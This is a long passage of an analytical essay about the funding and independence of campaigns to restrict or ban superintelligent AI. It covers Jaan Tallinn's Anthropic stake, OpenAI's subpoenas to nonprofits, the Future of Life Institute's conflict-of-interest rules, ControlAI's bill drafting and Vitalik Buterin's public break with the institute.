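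Tallinn's other answer is that he gives the profits away. In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, collected as *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a participant who is evidently Tallinn describes his policy as "invest (in startups) and redistribute". He concedes that this works badly if dangerous AI is only a few years away, because shares he cannot sell are of no use. Rzeczpospolita reports that he declined to comment on what he stood to gain from the listing.

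Giving the money away removes the motive of personal greed but creates a more awkward one, because the better Anthropic does, the more Tallinn can spend on preventing a catastrophe. His grants to the Safe AI Forum and Longview Philanthropy total $1.1 million, while a 1% move in Anthropic's share price changes the value of his stake by $156 million. He has funded other groups too, but even if his grants were ten times larger, they would come to less than a tenth of that change. A donor who reasons purely about consequences could persuade himself to go easy on the company that pays for his giving. The same problem will arise, on a larger scale, with the gifts that Anthropic's founders and staff are expected to make.

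For comparison, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that his stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion, according to QOSHE's *Fortunes Of Anthropic's Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*. He helps fund Leading the Future, and he may sincerely believe the rules it opposes are harmful. But the policy he is paying to promote would protect the value of his shares, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence would probably destroy much of the value of Tallinn's.

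### The OpenAI subpoenas

Brockman was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2025 the company used the same lawsuit to investigate who was paying its critics.

OpenAI had some reason to think its rivals were working together. In February 2025 Musk had made an unsolicited offer of $97.4 billion for the company. Its board unanimously rejected the offer, which the company called a "sham bid". In August OpenAI told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about helping to finance the takeover. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent, according to Fortune (2025).

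Each side in an American lawsuit can issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to people who are not involved in the case. OpenAI sent them to nonprofits. By 20 October 2025 at least seven had said publicly that they had received one, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* and other reports:

- the Future of Life Institute
- Ekō, which ran the petition alongside the Statement on Superintelligence
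- Encode
- the Midas Project, Tyler Johnston's watchdog
- the San Francisco Foundation, a local charitable foundation
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which opposed OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company

Only the first two campaign for international limits. Six of the seven had no part in Musk's lawsuit, but Encode had filed an amicus brief (a written argument from an outsider to the case) supporting his side.

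OpenAI asked for information about the groups' donors and for all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Zuckerberg, according to Particle News's summary of the reporting. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers, which have little to do with whether Musk was funding the group.

The groups denied the connection. Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, said that her organisation respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed, and that any suggestion of another motive was false. Gizmodo, citing The San Francisco Standard, reported that Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, did not have the documents about Musk and Meta that OpenAI wanted because they did not exist. Johnston said that the Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if it had asked. He also said that his group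 had criticised Musk's AI company even more harshly than it had OpenAI.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had become part of the broader legal dispute by siding with Musk early on. He said OpenAI wanted to preserve evidence and to find out whether critics who had recently become active had coordinated with Musk, and who was funding them. He added that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin, and that using a sheriff to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on aligning the bill with other standards.

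These reasons are fairly good for Encode, which had chosen to take a side in court, but much weaker for the other six. It is also legitimate to want to know whether a competitor was paying for a campaign. Critics of the AI safety movement ask the same question about Tallinn, and campaigners ask it about Leading the Future. But OpenAI could have asked each group whether it had received money from Musk or Meta and got a short answer. thezvi, a blogger who is often hostile to OpenAI, argued in *OpenAI #15* that the company could hardly have believed its own theory and was using the lawsuit to put pressure on its critics. No public evidence settles what OpenAI's lawyers believed. Some current and former OpenAI employees publicly criticised the tactic.

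The costs fell mostly on the recipients. A large company can send a subpoena at little cost, but a nonprofit with a few staff has to hire a lawyer, search years of messages and work out what it may lawfully withhold. Johnston said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project after seeing news reports about its subpoena, though nobody had shown that the group had done anything wrong. Without insurance, a small watchdog has to pay the whole cost of any lawsuit, and Johnston suggested that making a group uninsurable could be another way of restricting what it says.

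Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026, but press reports on the subpoenas do not say whether the groups handed over documents, OpenAI dropped its demands or a judge limited them.

### What came out

None of those reports describes evidence that Musk, Meta or Zuckerberg funded the groups. The Decoder called the suspected connection to Musk "unsubstantiated". One apparent clue was a company with "Tesla" in its name, but its owners told The San Francisco Standard that they had named it after their street, formerly Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it.

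Reporters found two links between Encode and Musk, both described in a news report that MEXC reposted. One was the amicus brief, a public document. The other was Encode's funding from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises and once funded.

Very little of Musk's money could have reached Encode that way. The institute had only $2.4 million left at the start of 2021, the year of Buterin's gift. Even if all of it had come from Musk, it would have been less than half a per cent of the institute's funds after the gift. Musk's role as an adviser does connect him to the institute, but it does not mean he chose whom it funded.

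OpenAI has apparently produced no evidence that a rival paid its critics, though it had a strong motive to publicise any payment it found and legal powers that journalists lack. This is moderate evidence that there was no payment to find, at least from Musk or Meta. It would be stronger evidence if the public knew how much the groups had to hand over. A rival could still have paid a critic secretly, because a gift through a donor-advised fund could leave no public link to the donor, and the groups have an interest in denying such payments.

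OpenAI did not need a subpoena to find a financial link between Encode and a shareholder in a rival company, because Tallinn's stake in Anthropic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for Encode were already public.

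## The campaigns' case for their independence and what they disclose

Outsiders could see the link between Tallinn and Encode because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations. The campaigns themselves vary widely in what they publish. The Future of Life Institute puts its audited accounts and conflict-of-interest policy online, while ControlAI is open about its lobbying but discloses almost nothing about its finances.

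### The campaigns' case

The campaigns' best defence is that hardly anyone besides their current donors would fund them. AI companies are unlikely to fund a ban on the systems they hope to build, and few people donate to stop something that does not exist yet. CeSIA's appeal for the Global Call still had no pledges nine days before it closed, even though Nobel laureates had signed the call three months earlier. A campaign that refused Tallinn's or Buterin's money might have to shut down.

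This is only partly convincing. The Future of Life Institute received only about $37,000 from outsiders in 2025, but it hardly tried to raise more. It also refuses money from large technology companies, from companies trying to build AI as capable as people (it names Anthropic and SpaceXAI), and from all governments. Stop Killer Robots takes government grants, so public money is available for this kind of campaign.

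Some foundations outside effective altruism also fund work on AI policy. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* lists the Hewlett Foundation and the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, among the fund's partners. The fund says its grantees have won legal protections against social scoring and biometric surveillance, which resemble some of the red lines the Global Call proposes. It does not mention funding a campaign for a treaty. The claim that few other donors would pay is therefore stronger for campaigns to ban superintelligence than for campaigns for red lines in general.

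The institute also makes an argument that the other groups cannot, which is that Buterin's gift helps to "guarantee the independence necessary to pursue our mission without compromise" and that he has no role in its decisions. His public break with the institute in 2026 supports this, since it cost the institute nothing. But the endowment doesn't protect the institute from the people who control it.

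Campaigners can also argue that nobody needs to trust them, because anyone can check their claims. This argument is stronger for a legal text than for the claim that superintelligence could cause human extinction. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* sets out the prohibition and the monitoring powers clause by clause, so a lawyer can look for loopholes without knowing who paid for the drafting. But few legislators can assess the technical evidence about extinction, so they have to decide whose judgement to trust, which makes it reasonable to ask about funding.

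### The Future of Life Institute and Tallinn

In the 2024 version of its finances page, the Future of Life Institute said that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of" Tallinn, who has sat on its board since 2014 and has given it money. On the current page, the institute describes him as just one of five directors, bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules as the rest, and denies that any other donor has influence.

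The Future of Life Institute's other pages don't quite match. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* still describes Tallinn as an exception. On its donation page, the institute tells prospective donors that donors do not influence its positions, and mentions no exception.

The institute has also changed its description of who decides its policy positions. According to the 2024 page, the board and staff decided them together, but the current page has staff developing them and the board making sure they fit the institute's mission. The new description gives the directors, including Tallinn, a smaller role, but the pages don't show whether the procedure itself changed.

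Tallinn's shares in Anthropic matter more to the institute's independence than his donations do, because he would have a vote on its board even if he had never given it anything. His stake was worth roughly $15 billion after the listing, if Forbes is right about its size. The institute doesn't mention the stake when it explains his role, though on the same page it names Anthropic as a company whose money it refuses.

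The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) covers a stake like this in principle. It requires anyone making decisions for the institute to put its interests first, and it treats any financial interest that might influence a director's judgement, or appear to, as a potential conflict. It exempts remote interests, such as shares in a mutual fund that owns a little of a company's stock, but a personal stake of about 1% in a leading AI company is not remote.

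If the board has to approve a call to prohibit superintelligence, Tallinn should tell the other directors about his shares, and may argue that the shares do not affect his judgement. He then leaves while the other four decide whether he has a conflict. If they decide he does, he can give them relevant information but must leave again before the final discussion and vote.

The rest of the procedure does not fit this example, because the institute wrote it mainly for transactions, such as hiring a company that a director owns. The remaining directors have to consider whether the deal is fair and whether they could get a better one, and neither question applies to a position on superintelligence.

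The annual declaration has a similar gap. Directors must list organisations that they run, work for, or own as a sole proprietor or partner, if the institute has a relationship with them. They must also list any institute transaction that might involve a conflict. Tallinn is an ordinary shareholder in Anthropic, and the institute takes no money from the company, so he could probably leave his shares off the form without breaking the policy.

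The board must keep minutes of who disclosed an interest, who was present and how they voted, but the policy does not require it to publish them, or require directors to publish their shareholdings. Outsiders cannot tell whether Tallinn has ever recused himself. This is weak evidence that his shares affect the institute's positions, because the other four directors can outvote him. But the institute is asking the public to trust its procedure, and it could easily let them check by publishing his recusals.

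The policy is better suited to decisions about pay. When the board sets a director's pay, it must exclude anyone who gets a substantial part of their income from the institute, compare salaries at similar organisations, and record the vote. The institute paid two of its directors a total of about $804,000 in 2025. If those payments were a substantial part of both directors' incomes, only three of the board's five directors could have voted on them.

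The claim that no donor other than Tallinn has influence also needs a qualification. In its 2025 accounts, the Future of Life Institute reports that its executive director sits on the board of the Lightcone Foundation, which supplies almost all of the institute's money. The assurance on the finances page does not mention this.

The institute filed these accounts in the German parliament's lobby register, and ProPublica has its American tax returns for 2014 to 2024. The institute also says it is listed in the EU Transparency Register, a public list of organisations that lobby the EU's institutions. Nonprofits on that register must name any funder who provides more than 10% of their annual budget and more than €10,000.

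Ten percent of the institute's 2025 spending was about $4.6 million. Only Lightcone gave more than that, so the rule would not require the institute to name Buterin, whose money Lightcone holds. A group with CeSIA's first-year budget would have to name anyone who gave more than about $34,000. The rule can therefore give a donor to a rich campaign more privacy than a much smaller donor to a poor one.

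### What the other campaigns publish

In its December 2025 appeal, CeSIA was unusually precise about the money it hoped to get through Longview Philanthropy. But Longview passes on other people's money, so readers cannot tell from its name who the original donors would be.

The Future Society is an American charity, so its tax returns are public, but they do not name its donors. Its $155,000 from the Future of Life Institute is public knowledge because the institute had to report the grants. In the launch release of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the organisers call both CeSIA and The Future Society "independent" without naming any of their funders. They could have listed each organiser's largest grants in the same paragraph.

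PauseAI has published its total spending since 2023 and the budget it needs. Those figures show that it is small and short of money, which is relevant to critics of the "Doomer Industrial Complex". To judge its independence, readers also need to know how much of its money came from its largest donor. A group with twenty donors could survive losing any one of them if they gave equal amounts, but might not if one gave most of the money.

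ControlAI discloses the least about its funding. Its British company files the shortest form of accounts, which leaves out income and spending, and its American arm does not have to name its donors. Britain's register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so ControlAI's own staff do not have to join it. Its only known donor is Tallinn, whom journalists identified in September 2026. The amount he gives is not public.

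ControlAI is much more open about its lobbying. On its page about its work in Britain, it says it advises MPs on legislation, amendments and debates. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how it worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on a proposal to let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Many companies that lobby ministers publish nothing as detailed.

| Organisation | Accounts | Donors on record | Rules on conflicts and company money | What a reader would still need to know |
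|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Audited accounts and US tax returns | Buterin, Musk, Tallinn, Lightcone | Published conflict policy; refuses money from AI companies and governments | Whether Tallinn has ever stood aside from a decision |
| CeSIA | First-year budget and figures in its appeals | Longview, for a recommendation not yet paid in December 2025 | Unclear | Whose money Longview would pass on |
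| The Future Society | US tax returns | Future of Life Institute, $155,000 | Unclear | Its largest current funders |
| ControlAI | British accounts without income or spending | Tallinn, according to journalists | Unclear | How much Tallinn gives, and who else gives |
| PauseAI | Total spending since 2023 and a budget | Members in France; grants | Unclear | Its largest donor's share |

It is also unclear which of the other four groups have entries in the EU register. Their rules may be as strict as the institute's, but the institute's claim of independence is much easier to test because of the documents it has published, some of which are embarrassing.

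### What a coalition protects against

Campaigns also try to show their independence by gathering supporters who have nothing to gain. The people who signed the Global Call had no obvious financial reason to do so, and some had a reason not to. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind both signed, although red lines would bind their employers. This is good evidence that the signatories agree with the text, since the campaign's donors could not have bought all those signatures.

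Signatories can have ties to a campaign's funders that a list of signatures does not show. Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, signed the Global Call. Both belong to The Elders, which received an unknown share of a Future of Life Institute grant. The grant cannot have been a payment for signing, since the institute did not organise the Global Call, and The Elders have long worked on several global threats. But the two signatures are not support from entirely outside the network.

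The list also omits everyone who declined. A list of 200 prominent signatories could represent half of those invited, if the organisers approached 400 people, or only 2%, if they approached 10,000. Organisers also choose whom to invite, and they naturally start with people who are likely to agree.

The Global Call had three organisers and 20 partner organisations at its launch. Having several organisers means that a funder who wants to change the text has to persuade more than one of them, and that the campaign can continue if one runs out of money. This protection depends on the organisers having different funders. Two of the three had links to the Future of Life Institute's grants, though the sums were small and came years earlier. By July 2026 only CeSIA and The Future Society were managing the campaign, so it had less of this protection than at the start.

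The brevity of the Statement on Superintelligence is another safeguard. Its single sentence leaves no room for the licences, thresholds and exemptions that could quietly favour one company. It also allows people who agree on little else to sign, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

Signatories of the statement approve one sentence, and campaigners can then use their names to support much more specific demands that the signatories never saw. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* cites the statement as evidence of political momentum behind an international ban. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said that it was not a ban in the usual sense.

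The number of British legislators who support limits on AI may depend on the wording. More than 125 signed ControlAI's statement, which calls for binding regulation. By mid-September 2026, just over 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a superintelligence ban, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). ControlAI had spent sixteen months collecting its 125 names, so some of the difference may be due to time. Even so, 70 is the better measure of support for a ban.

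Pooled funds, by contrast, protect recipients from individual donors. The European AI & Society Fund raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months, an average of about €556,000 each. Since 2020 it has awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries. If an average partner left in protest at a grantee's campaign, the fund would lose about an eighteenth of its money, and the grantee might not be affected.

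Pooling does not protect against donors who agree with one another. The fund's partners use it to "forge collective strategies" as well as to make grants, and the announcement does not explain who picks the grantees. Pooling can also make it harder for an unpopular campaign to get money. Suppose each of 18 foundations, deciding separately, has a 10% chance of funding a campaign. The campaign then has about an 85% chance of getting at least one grant. If the foundations make only one joint decision instead, its chance may be only 10%. Foundations influence one another, so the real difference would be smaller, but a campaign with an unusual demand may do better with separate donors than with one pool of sympathetic donors.

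### Who wrote the superintelligence bills

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States put forward bills to ban superintelligence within a few days of each other. Perrigo (2026) covered both bills for TIME in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. ControlAI had worked on both, which led to an argument about how much of that work it had disclosed.

ControlAI had been open about its role in the British bill from the start. It published its *UK ASI Draft Bill* before any MP had introduced the bill, and said there that it had written the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and that MPs who supported its campaign would soon introduce it. Sobel did so on 8 September. MLex, a regulatory news service, had identified ControlAI as the drafter the day before, in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

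Sobel had also acknowledged the relationship publicly. In an article for PoliticsHome, a political news site, he wrote that he supported ControlAI's call for binding regulation. In the House of Commons, he thanked the group for its help with the bill, though the bill's page on Parliament's website does not mention it. Campaign groups often draft bills for British MPs who are not in the government, because those MPs get little legal help of their own.

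Few such bills become law. Sobel's was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on 13 November, but it was unlikely to get much further without the government's support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

ControlAI had a smaller role in the American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September. According to Perrigo, the group "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". Wired reported the next day that ControlAI's American division had provided input. Later that month, Miotti wrote that ControlAI had shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties.

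According to Miotti, ControlAI's American draft would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, as his office describes it, would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running, so he did not simply adopt ControlAI's draft. Both texts would have the United States seek an international ban. ControlAI may well have influenced that part of Sanders's bill, but campaigners had been asking for such a ban for years.

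On 14 September the writer Sayer Ji claimed on X that the bill Sanders had introduced "was drafted in London" and that ControlAI had "admitted it to TIME". RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeated the claim the same day and reproduced Ji's evidence. That evidence included Perrigo's sentence that ControlAI had only consulted on the American bill, which contradicts the claim.

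Ji had also attributed Perrigo's sentence to Miotti, which made a reporter's description look like a confession. A Turkish article with the same passage, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*, instead quotes Miotti as saying that a national law cannot stop another country from building superintelligence. The article also says that Sanders had announced his bill but not yet introduced it. ControlAI had already advertised on its website that it wrote the British bill, so it could hardly have "admitted" this.

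Ji corrected his article on 9 November, eight weeks later. He acknowledged that ControlAI had written one bill and consulted on the other. He also withdrew his statement that the parliamentary record did not disclose the group's role, because Sobel had thanked it in the Commons. He maintained that the corrections did not affect his main findings, and that neither sponsor had said in press materials who wrote the text.

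That last criticism has some force in the American case, because the public learned of ControlAI's involvement from reporters five days after Sanders announced the bill. A sentence disclosing it in his announcement would have avoided the dispute. The criticism is much weaker in the British case, where the drafter had published both the text and its own name.

Ji also argued that the American bill would favour Anthropic, which is partly owned by Tallinn, a supporter of ControlAI. The bill's definition of a banned system extends to systems that someone could easily modify to make them dangerous. That is a greater problem for developers who let anyone download their models than for Anthropic, which does not.

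Anthropic might gain something from that clause, but the rest of the bill would probably hurt it far more. The pause would stop its work on advanced models too. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, lists penalties for breaking the rules that include the "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. A donor trying to protect Anthropic's profits would have had good reason to oppose this bill.

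Neither ControlAI nor Tallinn has published how much he gives the group. His views could matter a great deal to what ControlAI puts in its next draft if he provides most of its budget, but much less if he is one of many donors. ControlAI could settle this by publishing his share of its budget, and its openness about the British bill makes its silence on the money harder to justify.

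## Do donors decide what campaigns ask for?

Donors can shape what campaigns ask for by steering or by selection. In steering, a donor gets an organisation he funds to change its demands. In selection, donors don't try to change any group's demands, but fund the groups they agree with and let the others run out of money. If ControlAI published Tallinn's share of its budget, readers would learn how much influence he could have over its demands, but not whether he uses it.

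Donors could change what campaigns ask for just by choosing which groups to fund. Suppose 20 small groups want limits on AI, and half of them want a ban on superintelligence while the other half want compulsory safety tests. Donors who favor a ban fund eight of the groups that want one and only two of the others, and the remaining ten close. Two years later, 80% of the surviving groups want a ban, and all of them could truthfully tell a journalist that no donor ever told them what to say.

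Evidence that a donor steers a group would come from inside the group, such as demands that move towards the donor's views soon after a grant arrives, or conditions in the grant agreement. The best test is a disagreement between the two, because outsiders can see which one gives way. Donors may also select groups that already share their views. Evidence of this lies in the applications they rejected, so a study of only the surviving campaigns will miss it.

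### Buterin's break with the Future of Life Institute

One such disagreement became public on 13 March 2026. Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift of cryptocurrency still pays for almost everything the Future of Life Institute does. After seeing posts that connected him with its policy work, he wrote on X to correct the record, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*.

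Buterin expected the institute to get between $10 million and $25 million for his tokens, but it got about $500 million (Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*). The institute had shown him a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as promoting peace and helping people find out what is true. Buterin wrote that it had since made "cultural and political action" its primary method, which was "quite different from the original approach".

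Buterin fears that large sums spent on coordinated political action will cause a backlash, or lead to rules that are "both authoritarian and fragile" even if nobody intended that. His example was the institute's work on biological weapons, which relies on making AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. He pointed out that people can get round these refusals, for instance by retraining a model. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes his prediction that this will lead campaigners to want to ban open-source AI, and then to help one "good-guy" company dominate the world. He also expects governments to exempt their own security agencies from any restrictions, although he thinks those agencies are often a source of the danger.

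The worry about open-source AI has some basis, since Senator Sanders's bill would be hardest on developers who let anyone download their models. But ControlAI, not the institute, is on record as having advised on that bill. Buterin's further claim, that a single company would end up favoured, is less convincing, because the institute's Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would apply to every company.

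According to Buterin, the institute said it made the change because AI was advancing quickly and somebody had to counter the AI companies' lobbying budgets. The institute did not immediately respond to CoinDesk, which published Malwa's article. The institute's point about lobbying is fair, since Leading the Future and its affiliates announced that they had raised more than $140 million, about three times the institute's total spending in 2025.

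Buterin's complaint is good evidence that the institute does not just ask for whatever its largest donor wants. According to Malwa, he had raised his concerns with the institute on "several occasions" before he went public. The institute kept campaigning, and six months after his post it signed the statement urging governments to restrict recursive self-improvement.

Buterin may still have had some influence. He liked the institute's recent Pro-Human AI Declaration, which he said united conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and its recent research on preventing AI from concentrating power. His private complaints could have encouraged both. But the declaration is itself political campaigning, so the institute had not given up the method he objected to.

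The case is much weaker evidence about other donors, because Buterin gave everything at once and without conditions, so he had no later grant to withhold. A donor who pays half of a group's salaries every year can expect the group to listen more carefully. CeSIA or PauseAI could not ignore a major funder as easily as the institute ignored Buterin.

Buterin also unintentionally determined the size of the campaign through his donation, though he had no say in its content. If his tokens had sold for $25 million, the most he expected, the institute would have spent it all in under seven months at its 2025 rate.

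### To whom an endowed group answers

If the Future of Life Institute's largest donor cannot change its course, it is hard to see who outside it can. Union members can vote out their leaders, and groups that depend on annual grants have to persuade their funders again each year. In its FAQ, the institute mentions "community input" into its policy positions but does not specify whose, and its board controls the money. A state attorney general can act against an American charity that misuses its assets, but running an unwise campaign is not misuse, and donors generally cannot recover unconditional gifts.

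The two complaints, that donors control the campaigns and that the campaigns answer to nobody, therefore call for opposite remedies. A veto for Buterin would have made the institute more accountable but less independent. The institute could become more accountable without giving donors power if it appointed directors from outside its own circle or published how its board votes.

Buterin can still decide where his next gift goes. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that his recent funding includes about $40 million for research on secure hardware and systems, which fits his preference for defensive technology over regulation. Campaigns seeking his money now know that political campaigning is unlikely to attract it.

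### Groups that funders turned down

The best-documented refusals involve the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for much less than a ban. It started in 2023 with money from private donors and a programme called Lightspeed Grants. It wanted compulsory audits of the most advanced AI systems and a small government office that could block a release if an audit was inadequate.

At first the centre had little trouble raising money. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a single half-hour video call. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, estimated that it took him about one hour to raise a year's salary for a new employee and 80 hours to find the employee. In 2025 the centre's funding fell by more than half. When he appealed to the public that May, it needed $1.6 million a year and had $150,000 left, enough for about five weeks.

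Green-Lowe listed eight funders he had approached without success, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. They told him they had found better opportunities, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that other people had advised them against funding the centre. None gave him a specific criticism of its work. Within weeks, Kraus announced in the centre's newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, that the centre was closing for lack of funds.

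The funders may have had ordinary doubts about how the centre was run. It began with four volunteers who had no political experience, and most of them soon left. Some funding for advocacy also remained. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported the centre's closure and, in the same issue, the launch of the Alliance for Secure AI, another group that campaigns for AI safety.

The refusals also don't fit a simple theory of what donors like. Donors who wanted the most extreme demands might well have dropped a group that asked only for audits. But Longview, which turned the centre down in the first half of 2025, recommended CeSIA and its red lines for $2 million that December, which it should not have done if funders were avoiding anything that would restrict AI companies. The two groups differed in many other ways, including their staff, their country and whether they lobbied Congress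 or the UN, and any of these could explain the different decisions.

The centre's experience also shows that a campaign's audience can influence its demands. Green-Lowe believed that a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits, if governments could enact and enforce one. He did not ask for it because congressional staff responded with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting, whereas talk of audits got him invited back. In April 2025 the centre rewrote its model law to rely more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy, to attract Republican support. Green-Lowe had little reason to protect donors, since most of them had just turned him down, though an outsider comparing the two versions might have suspected their influence.

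CeSIA made a similar adjustment. It planned to ask the G7 countries only to promise to build the capacity for a coordinated slowdown. They would use it after an extreme warning or if an AI system crossed a red line. CeSIA chose this request because governments would accept it more readily than immediate action.

PauseAI has had trouble raising money despite strong interest from volunteers. In its June 2026 appeal, it warned that its money was running out and reported that about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, faster than it could take them in. Funders can have reasons to hesitate that are unrelated to the demand for a pause. PauseAI itself expects objections that public opinion has little effect on decisions like this, that a mass movement cannot grow fast enough, and that it might polarise the issue or turn against AI in general. A failed protest movement can also discredit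 its cause, whereas a failed research grant usually only wastes money.

CeSIA also said it had talked to like-minded organisations active at the UN, and that they "won't work on red lines". It did not name them or give their reasons. They may have thought a treaty was unrealistic, had funders who thought so, or had other work to do. CeSIA had an incentive to mention their refusal, because donors are more likely to pay for something that nobody else will do. If its account is right, though, a few funders could largely decide whether anyone lobbies the UN for red lines.

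### The reasons funders give

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives an example of the kind of influence the funder admires, a 1991 report by Ash Carter and others on the control of nuclear weapons in a disintegrating Soviet Union. The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then introduced a law, which Carter helped draft, that provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals.

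A funder who hopes to repeat that success will look for experts whom senators will listen to, and is less likely to pay for marches. Besides giving money, a funder can help proposals reach Congress, as Carnegie's president did by arranging the meeting. There is no sign that he had to change the report's conclusions to do it.

Tax rules also favour research over lobbying. The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4), like ControlAI's American arm, and many foundations and donor-advised funds will not support such groups. A foundation that does not oppose a ban may still find it easier to fund a research institute.

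Funders rarely explain individual refusals. In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the EA Forum, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy responded to what he saw as misconceptions about its grants. He wrote that it declines most of the proposals it sees, for many reasons, so the reason can't be inferred from a refusal alone. That is reasonable for any single refusal, but hundreds of them could still reveal a preference, and only the funder has the full list.

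Muehlhauser did not say in his post whether Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Open Philanthropy's money, would fund right-of-centre policy work. In the replies, a reader asked whether that meant it would not. An adviser may be open to a proposal that its donor would refuse, and applicants would see only the refusal.

Funders can also influence demands before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance has a section on ineligible subject areas. This saves applicants time, but a group that needs money may drop a demand after reading such a list, without ever having an application rejected.

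Bad publicity may have made donors more cautious. One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal, who works in government relations, wrote that opponents had successfully tied advocacy groups to their funders in the press, which made it riskier for prominent donors to support work on federal policy. The reader did not know whether this had affected the centre's donors. If it did, exposing donors had the unintended effect of helping to close a group that wanted audits, while secret donors did not face the same risk. Another reader suspected that donors with stakes in AI companies avoid groups that would slow those companies down, but conceded that Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, had funded the centre.

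### What happened to the civil rights movement

*Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, examines foundations' support for the black movement in the United States from the 1950s to 1980. Foundations mostly reacted to the protests, so their money could not have created the movement. They gave mainly to moderate organisations with professional staff, a pattern Jenkins and Eckert called channelling. The grants strengthened the part of the movement that worked through offices and courts rather than in the streets, so donors could influence the movement without changing anyone's opinions.

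The first of these findings does not apply to AI. Tallinn, Musk and Open Philanthropy were funding work on AI risk years before the first protests about it, so their funding cannot have been a reaction to protest. The preference for professionals may apply. PauseAI, which relies heavily on volunteers, has spent far less in total than Longview recommended for CeSIA's small professional team. But the Center for AI Policy closed even though its professional team included three people with at least a decade of experience on Capitol Hill.

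Megan Ming Francis, a political scientist, makes a stronger claim in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). In the early 1920s the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) concentrated on stopping lynching and mob violence. It was short of money, and a foundation called the Garland Fund was willing to help, but the fund's directors cared more about education and labour. Francis argues that their money helped to move the NAACP's main effort from racial violence to segregated schools. She calls this movement capture, meaning that funders use money to influence the agenda of an organisation that cannot easily refuse it.

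The legal historian John Fabian Witt questioned this in a published exchange with Francis. He thought the word "capture" gave too little credit to the NAACP's own leaders, who had strategic reasons for what they did. One of them, James Weldon Johnson, was also a director of the Garland Fund, so influence could run in both directions. The school campaign eventually led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so an agenda that donors helped choose can still do a great deal of good. Francis is concerned with what the NAACP gave up to pursue the school campaign.

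Nobody has documented a comparable change in a campaign for limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute did change its approach after Buterin's gift, but against his wishes. Tallinn is more like Johnson, since he sits on the institute's board and also funds other groups. If there has been an exchange of influence like the one between the NAACP and the Garland Fund, it is more likely to have been between the institute and Tallinn than between the institute and Buterin.

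### Extinction and present harms

Critics also accuse these donors of drawing money and attention away from the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies such harms, argued in a 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, that rich supporters of effective altruism were directing AI research towards speculative catastrophes and neglecting people harmed by existing systems.

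Donors took money away from work on present harms only if they would otherwise have funded it, which seems unlikely for most of them. Tallinn gives because he thinks AI could end humanity, and the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving has gone to global health. The campaigns more plausibly took politicians' time away from present harms. The Center for AI Policy met most of the congressional staff responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter, time they could have spent hearing about problems such as biased hiring software.

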